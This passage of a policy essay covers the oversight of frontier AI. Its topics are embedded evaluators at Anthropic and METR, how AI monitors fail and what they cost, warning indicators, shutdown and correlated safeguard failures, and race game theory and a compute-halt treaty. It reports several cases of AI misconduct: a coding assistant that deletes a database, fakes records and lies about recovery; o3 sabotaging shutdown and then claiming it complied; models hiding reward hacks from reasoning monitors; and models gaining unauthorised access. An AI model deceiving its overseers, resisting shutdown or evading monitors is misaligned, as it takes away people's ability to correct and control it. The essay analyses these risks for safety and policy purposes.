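All three reviews accept a low risk at least partly because the model could not do enough damage. This argument is reasonable for a weak model but stops holding as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" between its first report and its second. Anthropic was also less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Once a company can no longer argue that its model is too weak, it has to show that the model will not do serious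 harm or that people would stop it in time. METR found these parts of the argument least convincing.

Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors, likewise describes abilities and behaviour that undermine human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. It adds that companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the people in charge may struggle to check that oversight.

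Cotra thinks auditing is premature because companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions themselves and publish as much evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were.

A flawed safety case can still help because it sets out claims that critics can attack. METR, for example, expected Anthropic to revise its February report after the first round of criticism. This is a reason to write and publish safety cases, but a much weaker reason to let a company proceed because it has written one.

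### Embedded evaluators and their independence

The pressure to approve a model will be strong, because a company that has spent billions on one loses money every week it stays unused, and the company's assessors know this. Westover fears that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval. Embedded evaluators are meant to make this harder by letting outsiders examine the evidence themselves.

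METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on evidence from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a small number of its own tests. Anthropic could edit the published summary if METR approved the changes.

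On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (roughly, "Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-like access, with no veto over publishing risk analysis"; 春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six have company computers, a workspace, and almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In its November review, METR had the right to disclose any redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them.

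Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which it defines as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR fails this standard. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges estimates that the free model access METR accepts from the companies is worth millions of dollars, and also points to METR's past links with a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

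Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Staffing is also a problem, because METR has about 35 employees and placing six at each of the companies that signed the White House accord would take all of them.

METR's record contradicts part of this criticism. It has published findings that embarrass Anthropic, and Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic gave up its veto. But METR has no authority to stop Anthropic from using a model, even if it tells the public that the model is too dangerous to use.

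Evaluators also rely on employees being willing to talk to them. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 9 October for what the company called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety.

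Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. The three also wrote that they feared what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, evaluators could suffer even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss the three, because other employees may no longer know what they are allowed to say.

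SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to people in the company with the power to act. It does not protect them when they talk to a private evaluator such as METR. A law that relied on embedded evaluators would need to add that protection, or give the evaluators enough direct access that they rarely had to depend on employees taking the risk of talking to them.

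### When the tests understate the model

Suppose the threshold is 1% a month and the assessors put a company's risk at 0.3%. If the tests understate the model's danger by a factor of ten, the true risk is 3% a month, or about 31% over a year, yet the company has permission to continue at full speed. When permission depends on the tests, one mistake removes both the protection and the delay, whereas a compute cap would still have slowed the company down.

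Averaging the views of several assessors evens out differences in their judgment, but it does little to help when no test reveals an ability, because all of them will leave it out. Assessors can also all miss a flaw in a safeguard. After its first report, Anthropic discovered a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it had to change an earlier rating for chemical and biological risk to a worse one.

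A safety margin like the one in the European Code helps if it is large enough. If tests might miss as much ability as models gain in four months, a cautious regulator treats each model as though it were four months more advanced. Every company then reaches the threshold four months early, even if its tests were accurate. The regulator gains some protection by delaying every company, but loses part of the advantage of slowing companies only where there is evidence of danger.

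Embedded evaluators can see which jobs employees hand over to a model and how often it succeeds, which may reveal abilities that a formal test missed. With its greater access, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's August report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR reached that conclusion nearly four months after the date the report applied to, and people had been using the models in the meantime.

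Regulators can't learn how a model behaves in use until someone permits its use. They could therefore grant permission in stages, first letting a few employees use the model without giving it access to training code, then widening permission as records accumulate. This should catch unexpected abilities that show up in everyday work. But a model that deliberately behaves well until it has enough access would pass each stage, and its good record would be used to justify giving it more access.

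## Monitoring, shutdown and emergency response

A model that has passed every test can still get past its restrictions once it is in use, and the harm then depends on how quickly people respond. They have to notice signs of a problem and judge what they mean. Then someone with the authority to stop the system has to do so, the shutdown has to work, and people have to repair the damage.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites the timing OpenAI published for one such response. After one of OpenAI's agents reached an outside chatbot, the company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after that, so roughly nine tenths of the delay came after the review had begun. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, no alert reached OpenAI for about a week.

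### Warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow their approach from intelligence agencies, which used it during the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would suggest a system is slipping out of control. An *indication* is a documented case of that behaviour. An organisation decides in advance what to watch for and how it will respond to each finding, so that its staff do not have to settle this during an emergency. The report proposes seven indicators:

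| Indicator | What people might notice |
|---|---|
| Scheming | The system behaves well in tests and differently in use, or its written reasoning has gaps |
| Manipulation | It seeks out vulnerable users, or persuades staff or other AI systems to give it access |
| Deception | It misleads people or leaves out important facts |
| Self-preservation | It avoids shutdown, hides errors or returns to old behaviour after a safety update |
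| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It makes unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permission |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It did well in training but pursues the wrong goal, or uses harmful methods, in a new setting |
| Model and behaviour drift | Its reliability slowly declines, or the model changes without any record of it |

The warning levels depend on where these behaviours appear and how often. At level 1 they appear only in research, and at level 2 they appear occasionally in ordinary use. Level 3 means a consistent pattern across several deployments, or two indicators in the same system. At level 4, only destructive measures can restore a safe state, and the signs include widespread incidents, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.

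One of the report's cases shows how hard the scale is to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion, and falsely told its operators that they could not restore the earlier version. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Three indicators in one case are a sign of level 4, yet people contained the incident quickly. The scale does not specify whether one sign is enough to reach a level, so an organisation that adopts it should decide this beforehand.

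The report also names three limits of any such scale: loss of control may happen in a way nobody foresaw, the system may already be widely used by level 4, and AI systems act faster than people can respond. The first limit matters most for an underestimated system, because its overseers wrote the list of signs with a weaker system in mind.

### How well monitors work

Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents write, so companies use AI models to monitor other AI models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. It calls for independent evaluators to check several claims about the monitors, including that they cover every setting in which a company uses its agents, would detect a model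 running without authorisation, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

Most monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning, so they work best when the model writes down what it is doing. Google discovered by accident that training can weaken this kind of monitoring. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

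If the model made 100 reward hacks at the start, it would have left about 11 unmentioned. After a 26% rise in the total, it would have made 126 and left about 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled while a monitor that counted suspicious words showed a large improvement.

This was one small training run, and Google did not use it for any production model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other companies could make the same mistake without noticing, because the figure they are most likely to watch would improve.

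A monitor can also be weaker than people think because nobody has tested the monitored model for the relevant ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. People did not know this when the model came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team, where Lindsey works, studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The team has turned towards tools that inspect this activity directly. Some of these tools now support monitors that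 Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Monitoring works better today than its design alone would explain. David Rein of METR observes that current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour and leave a good deal of evidence in their reasoning and in computer logs. He warns that this evidence helps only if the agent cannot alter it, and wants companies to protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security system. If models get better at concealment faster than new monitoring tools improve, companies could see fewer alerts and mistake this for better behaviour.

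### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about a fifth as much compute as the activity it covers. Monitoring delays work only if agents have to wait for approval. Suppose an agent acts every ten seconds and a check takes two seconds. If every action has to wait for its check, the work takes 20% longer. If only the riskiest 5% of actions have to wait, it takes 1% longer. Checks that run after an action cause no delay, but some of the harm may already have happened.

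Delaying only risky actions requires engineers to know which actions are risky. A very capable agent might do harm through a series of actions that each look routine, and none of them would be delayed.

False alarms are expensive because people have to review them. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions. The company gets about 10,000 alerts a day, and only about one in 1,100 is real. If each reviewer can handle 100 alerts a day, the company needs 100 reviewers, and each sees a real case about once every 11 days. When real cases are that rare, reviewers easily stop looking carefully. The company could have a second AI model filter the alerts, but that model might miss the same things as the first.

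Even so, all of this slows progress far less than a compute cap would. That makes monitoring attractive to a company under competitive pressure, but it also means that monitoring delays AI development very little.

### Judging an alert and deciding to stop

An alert rarely shows what has happened. The agent may be malfunctioning or pursuing an aim of its own, or an employee may have told it to do something unusual. Even experts with plenty of time can struggle to judge such evidence, as METR did with the early warning threshold for Anthropic's July models, and an engineer on a night shift may have only minutes.

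Deciding quickly in an emergency is easier when most of the decision has been made beforehand. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that companies had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They also found that there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and that governments and companies disagreed about which signs to look for.

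RAND's proposals divide the work as follows:

- **Reporting:** Governments should consider making companies report AI risks and incidents. They should also set up channels through which employees can disclose problems, and protect those who use them.
- **Deciding:** Developers should write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly. Governments, developers and the public institutes that test AI should coordinate across sectors and borders.
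- **Preparing:** Developers should have fast and flexible containment measures ready. Governments should track compute and help to protect models from theft.

Neither these main recommendations nor California's SB 53 gives a government the power to order a shutdown. Even the law's 24-hour deadline for reporting the most urgent cases is long compared with the hours OpenAI had to act.

A company left to decide for itself may not shut down its agents when it should, even if its staff judge the evidence correctly. Suppose that stopping all its agents for a day costs a company $5 million, and that failing to stop them in a real emergency would cause $1 billion of damage. Stopping is worthwhile for society whenever the chance of a real emergency is above 0.5%. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, stopping is worthwhile for the company only above 5%. An alert with a 2% chance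 of being real would justify a shutdown for society, but the company would have a financial reason to carry on.

A rule made in advance can set the lower threshold. It can also let the engineer on duty stop the system without asking anyone, and require senior approval to restart it. The engineer then doesn't need courage to stop the system, and anyone who wants to restart it has to give reasons.

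Nearly all of these shutdowns would be unnecessary. If every alert had exactly a 0.5% chance of being real, the company would stop its agents about 200 times for each emergency. After the first fifty or so shutdowns, managers would probably want to raise the threshold. Stopping only the suspicious agents, or removing only their internet access, would make each false alarm less disruptive and the rule easier to keep. But these narrower measures work only if people have identified all of the agents involved.

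### Stopping the system

Deciding to shut down an AI system achieves nothing if the system can prevent the shutdown. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which Palisade Research gave AI models tasks in an environment that was due to shut down before they had finished. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Sabotage was less common when models were told more clearly that shutdown took priority, but some still did it. In some cases, a model claimed to have complied while describing what it had done to prevent the shutdown.

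The models resisted shutdown so that they could finish the task. A model trained to finish tasks might do this without caring about its own future, so these results do not show that the models wanted to survive. Better instructions and training may fix a model that is too persistent, but a model with a long-term plan could follow the instruction in every test and still resist shutdown later. In either case, it is safer to put the switch where the model cannot reach it, for example in equipment that cuts the power or the network connection from outside.

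An external shutdown switch works only on the machines it controls. Somani and colleagues write that containment may fail if a system has already gained control of substantial resources by the time people notice. They consider ordinary security measures, such as firewalls and malware detection, essential but possibly insufficient.

The time lost before a shutdown can therefore matter more than how well the switch works. Suppose an escaped system doubles its number of copies every half hour. If people stop it after 18 minutes, when a reviewer first looked in OpenAI's case, there are about 1.5 times as many copies as at the start. After 2 hours and 48 minutes, there are almost 50 times as many. Some of those copies may be on other organisations' computers or in other countries, where the company has no power to stop them.

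People may also come to depend on an AI system too heavily to shut it down, as the electricity company did. The emergency plan then has to include a way to keep the service going without the system, and staff have to practise it.

Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have or could get enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned model or an ordinary malfunction. They therefore want emergency plans that are easy to carry out, even if researchers solve alignment, because no one can guarantee that a complex system will never malfunction.

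### When safeguards fail together

Companies usually rely on several safeguards in the hope that one will work if another fails. Suppose a company has a barrier around its system, a monitor and an emergency switch, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a 5% chance that the system has an ability nobody has noticed, and that this one ability defeats all three safeguards. In the other 95% of cases, the safeguards still fail independently. The chance that all of them fail becomes

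0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

The risk is about 51 times higher than the company thinks, and better safeguards of the same kind hardly reduce it. If engineers improve all three safeguards so that each fails only 1% of the time, the total risk is still about 5%. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness doesn't help either. If the engineers instead halve the chance of the shared failure, the total risk falls to about 2.6%.

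When safeguards are independent, a system that gets past one will usually be caught by another, which warns people and lets them investigate and strengthen the rest. A system that can defeat all of them gives no such warning, so people may first learn of its ability from the damage it does.

Human error can also leave an AI system without several safeguards at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do. The models were not supposed to have internet access either, but they did because another organisation had set up the test environment incorrectly. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet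 after the testers had deliberately removed both the hacking safeguards and the block on internet access.

Removing a safeguard can be reasonable if the others hold, but the company then relies more on those others and should recheck them before removing it. Anthropic blamed its security practices and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

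Safeguards are less dependent on one another when they use different evidence. One monitor can read the model's reasoning while a second looks only at network traffic and a third inspects internal activity. A model that leaves its plans out of its reasoning might still reveal them through an unexpected network connection. It also helps if different people control each safeguard, so one stolen password or persuaded employee cannot disable them all.

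A monitor built from the same model as the agents it watches may miss the same problems they do or collude with them. An older model, or one from another company, is less likely to do so, but it may be too weak to understand what a newer model is doing. Casper and Mindermann treat ways to verify AI-run oversight as a research priority, which suggests that companies do not yet have a reliable method.

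Simple physical limits depend least on estimates of what an AI system can do. Whatever the system's abilities, a computer with no network connection is harder to escape from than a connected one with a clever filter. But an agent without a connection can do much less useful work, so companies have good reason to use the filter.

### What people can still undo

After a restriction fails, how much damage people can repair depends mainly on what they prepared beforehand. The coding assistant's operators could recover even though the assistant had told them it was impossible. An organisation should therefore never rely on the system involved to describe the damage or the available repairs.

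| Harm | Can people reverse it? | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or altered data | Usually | Backups that the system cannot reach |
| Misused passwords and accounts | Mostly, by replacing them | A complete list of what each system can access |
| Tampering with a successor model | Partly, by going back to an earlier version | Reliable records of when the tampering began |
| Copies of the model elsewhere | Only if people find and stop every copy | Strong security, and help from other companies and governments |
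| Leaked secrets | No | Limits on what the system can read |
| Deaths | No | Limits on what equipment the system can control |

Tampering with a successor may be the hardest of these to deal with honestly. Suppose a company discovers in June that a model has been altering its successor's training data since March. Going back to the February version would lose the company about four months of work. If its records didn't show when the tampering started, it might have to go back further, with no clear place to stop. Managers would be under great pressure to correct the successor with more training instead. But in research that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, safety training sometimes taught models with planted deceptive behaviour to hide it better.

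A developer can also make a harm irreversible by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download and run the model, and no emergency switch can shut down those copies. Casper and Mindermann report that models with public weights are about 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, and that users can remove the public models' safeguards fairly easily. A dangerous ability that appears in a private model this year could therefore appear next year in a public model that nobody can recall.

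Partly for such reasons, the Singapore Consensus now treats society's resilience as a separate area of safety research alongside prevention. This includes repairing weaknesses in critical software faster and sharing reports of serious incidents. Resilience would help against an escaped system because people can make the rest of the world harder to damage without knowing where the system is, but it takes years to build. The Singapore Consensus also found that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so companies are not using some of the safer practices available to them.

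A company that doubts its estimate of a model can limit the model to actions that people could undo. For example, it might let the model edit code that has secure backups but give it no access to secrets or dangerous equipment. This limits the damage from a wrong estimate even if the company does not know how the estimate is wrong. However, a capable system could still combine many small, reversible actions into something that people cannot reverse.

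## Rival companies and countries

A company's restrictions apply only to its own models. If it stops training while a less careful rival continues, the rival may build the same dangerous model slightly later. This is the usual objection to slowing down unilaterally, and it applies equally to countries.

The time gained when one developer pauses alone depends on how its rivals make progress. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its only rival and stops for two years. If the rival relies entirely on its own work, it catches up after six months and keeps going. Every later level of capability then arrives six months later than it would have without the pause, however long the pause lasts.

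A rival's progress may depend partly on the leader's. The rival can copy or steal the leader's methods, or train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). When the leader stops, such a rival runs out of new things to copy and slows down.

### How far ahead the United States is

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies halted, it thinks Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. Gan's 12-month limit on delay rests on the same judgment. The estimated lead and catch-up time imply that Chinese companies would advance at between a third and two thirds of their present speed without new American models to copy.

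In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months. Nobody has tested this estimate.

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, puts its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

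Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site with 7% of the record is about 27 months behind, and the record was indeed 80,000 in August 2024. Horinger should reach 141,000 in early 2028, a level an American site had passed by February 2025.

A country can spread its computing over many sites, so chip production matters more than any one data center. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte, nearly three times as much in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two ratios for each year gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

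American policy could narrow this gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chinese developers are therefore more than two years behind in data centres but only four to eight months behind in models. Copying would explain much of the difference, which supports the AI Futures Project's view that Chinese developers would slow down if the leaders did. But they may also use chips more efficiently or rent them abroad, and neither would stop if American companies paused.

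The risk of theft weakens the case for racing. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems, so China could steal a very capable model soon after an American company trained it. If companies slowed capability research and improved their security quickly, the United States might even have a larger lead when it mattered most.

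The group's fallback, speeding up again if China is about to overtake, requires the government to know how capable Chinese models are. American evaluators already struggle to measure American models they can test directly, and they would know much less about an unreleased Chinese one.

China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although many Americans describe such a race, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that an American effort to get there first could provoke China to start racing. The United States might then lose the race, end up in a war or lose control of the AI it was building.

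### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium say that each state would do better to race, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a game in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. There is no such risk if the winner paused.

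Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*. *W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if the loser does just as well. A catastrophe costs each state *C*. A state's expected payoff is

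*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*],

where *p* is its chance of winning, *s* is the chance that its own win would be safe, and *r* is the same for its rival. Both *s* and *r* are 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

If two equal states make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. In the main version of the game, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The table shows what a state can expect against an equal rival when the winner takes everything.

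| Choices | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the critics are right. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both states would do better if both paused. When *C* is 10, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. When *C* is 3, each state does best by copying the other, so they may both pause or both race.

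Two formulas give the exact conditions. If the rival pauses, pausing is a state's best choice when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is best when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

In both, *s* is 0.85 and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing alone helps and equals (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* is technological uncertainty. The larger *σ* is, the less a lead or a sprint affects who wins. The main version sets *σ* at 0.1, so *B* is 1.5. For equal states in a winner-takes-all race, the thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9.

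Between those values, whether a state should pause depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. If *C* is 3, it should pause when it thinks that likelihood is at least 48%. The threshold rises to 79% if *C* is 2 and falls to 20% if *C* is 5. Inspections are therefore most useful to states that fear a catastrophe only moderately, because those states need the most reassurance.

A large lead can make matters worse. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway and wants to win safely. But the laggard would pause only if *C* were above about 3.7, so it races in the hope of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

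Sharing the benefits makes pausing easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states can agree to pause once *C* exceeds 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling *σ* has about the same effect. Underestimating the danger makes pausing harder. If both states believe that racing carries a 5% risk, *C* has to exceed 2.9 before they can agree to pause, so they could race when they would have paused had they known the true risk.

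The game favors pausing because it assumes that a pause removes all of the danger. It also has only two players, who each choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to achieve. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

They also conjecture that a pause becomes more stable if neither side knows exactly how far ahead it is. Rendall and colleagues warn that the same uncertainty could lead to war, because AI is much harder to count than missiles and two states could each expect to win.

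A state's actions depend on what its leaders believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues cite international summits and new public AI safety institutes as evidence that governments have taken the danger more seriously since 2023. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" implies a high *W* and a low *C*, almost the opposite of what a moratorium needs.

### When racing continues despite shared ruin

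Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a gloomier conclusion with a model that first appeared in December 2025. Two players are already racing, and the game ends when one of them deploys its system. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system works as intended and is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise both players suffer ruin, which costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

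- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], regardless of *D*.

Suppose that *π* is 0.85, *I* is 1, *V* is 10, *D* is 100 and the winner takes everything. The leader can expect 8.5 − 15 − 1 = −7.5, and the follower can expect −15. Each player deploys to avoid being the follower, although both expect a loss on average. Without a rival, deployment would be worthwhile only if *V* were above about 18.8, but with one, each player prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds about 1.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* is 1,000, the region extends to about 178, so a worse catastrophe makes it larger.

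The two models differ in what happens when a player holds back. Tan assumes that the rival then deploys at once, with the same chance of ruin, so holding back protects nobody. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses makes its own win safe, and if both states pause, the danger disappears. In Tan's example, two players who both kept their systems switched off would each get 0, far better than −7.5. Tan accepts that restraint can be stable before a race begins, but says the model describes a race already under way.

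Tan's model therefore applies best when neither side can see whether the other has stopped. If inspectors could reliably show that a rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader would have time to wait. But if the rival was close to deploying, the same inspections might reveal this and set off a rush to deploy. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a promise to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to get about 48% of the prize for the players to wait as long as society would want.

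The race becomes harder to stop when each competitor thinks it is more careful than its rivals. If a company believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 85% chance, and it counts ruin as a loss of 100, then deploying first reduces its expected loss by 5. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the company would deploy even a worthless system to keep the rival from deploying first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk.

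Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would be just as large afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training after the incidents of 2026, but only for weeks. A company that is a few months ahead can pause for that long without losing its lead, so these pauses are weak evidence against Tan's prediction.

### An agreement to stop large training runs

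Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement that would stop the race by making large training runs illegal everywhere. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes building superintelligence with anything like current methods would likely cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, and other powers could join them later.

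The agreement measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train another model on that scale. People could still use existing models.

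Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored data centre. An H100 can do very roughly 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would pass the lower threshold in about a week but need about two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster could not do much harm quickly.

Within one country, auditors can compare a company's compute reports with its records. Two hostile governments need to be sure that no hidden data centres exist, so the coalition would have to find the chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues propose using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to track because very few factories make them. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant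 devices that could detect whether a chip was training a model or only running one.

Limits on compute become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today. Some improvements come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

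The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can have an idea without using a data centre, and tracking people does little good if AI models do the research.

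Like a compute cap, the agreement does not depend on capability tests. But it lets people keep using existing models, which Scher and colleagues assumed in November 2025 were not dangerous. METR has since tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. If today's models can already do much of the work of building better ones, the coalition would also have to control how people use them, which is much harder because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few.

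Countries outside the coalition would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment. Violators would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors and accepting some risk of authoritarian abuse.

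Members would keep their chips, so a country that left the agreement could resume training quickly. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them would mean a restart took a decade or more, but people would also lose the AI they already use. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, but worries that chips would pile up meanwhile and that companies could put them all into capability research at once if the agreement collapsed. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this risk.

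Scher and colleagues think the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but admit that governments lacked the will to adopt it. They suggest that governments start by exchanging information and add obligations as trust grows, much as in earlier arms control agreements.

### An off switch, and whether governments can still build one

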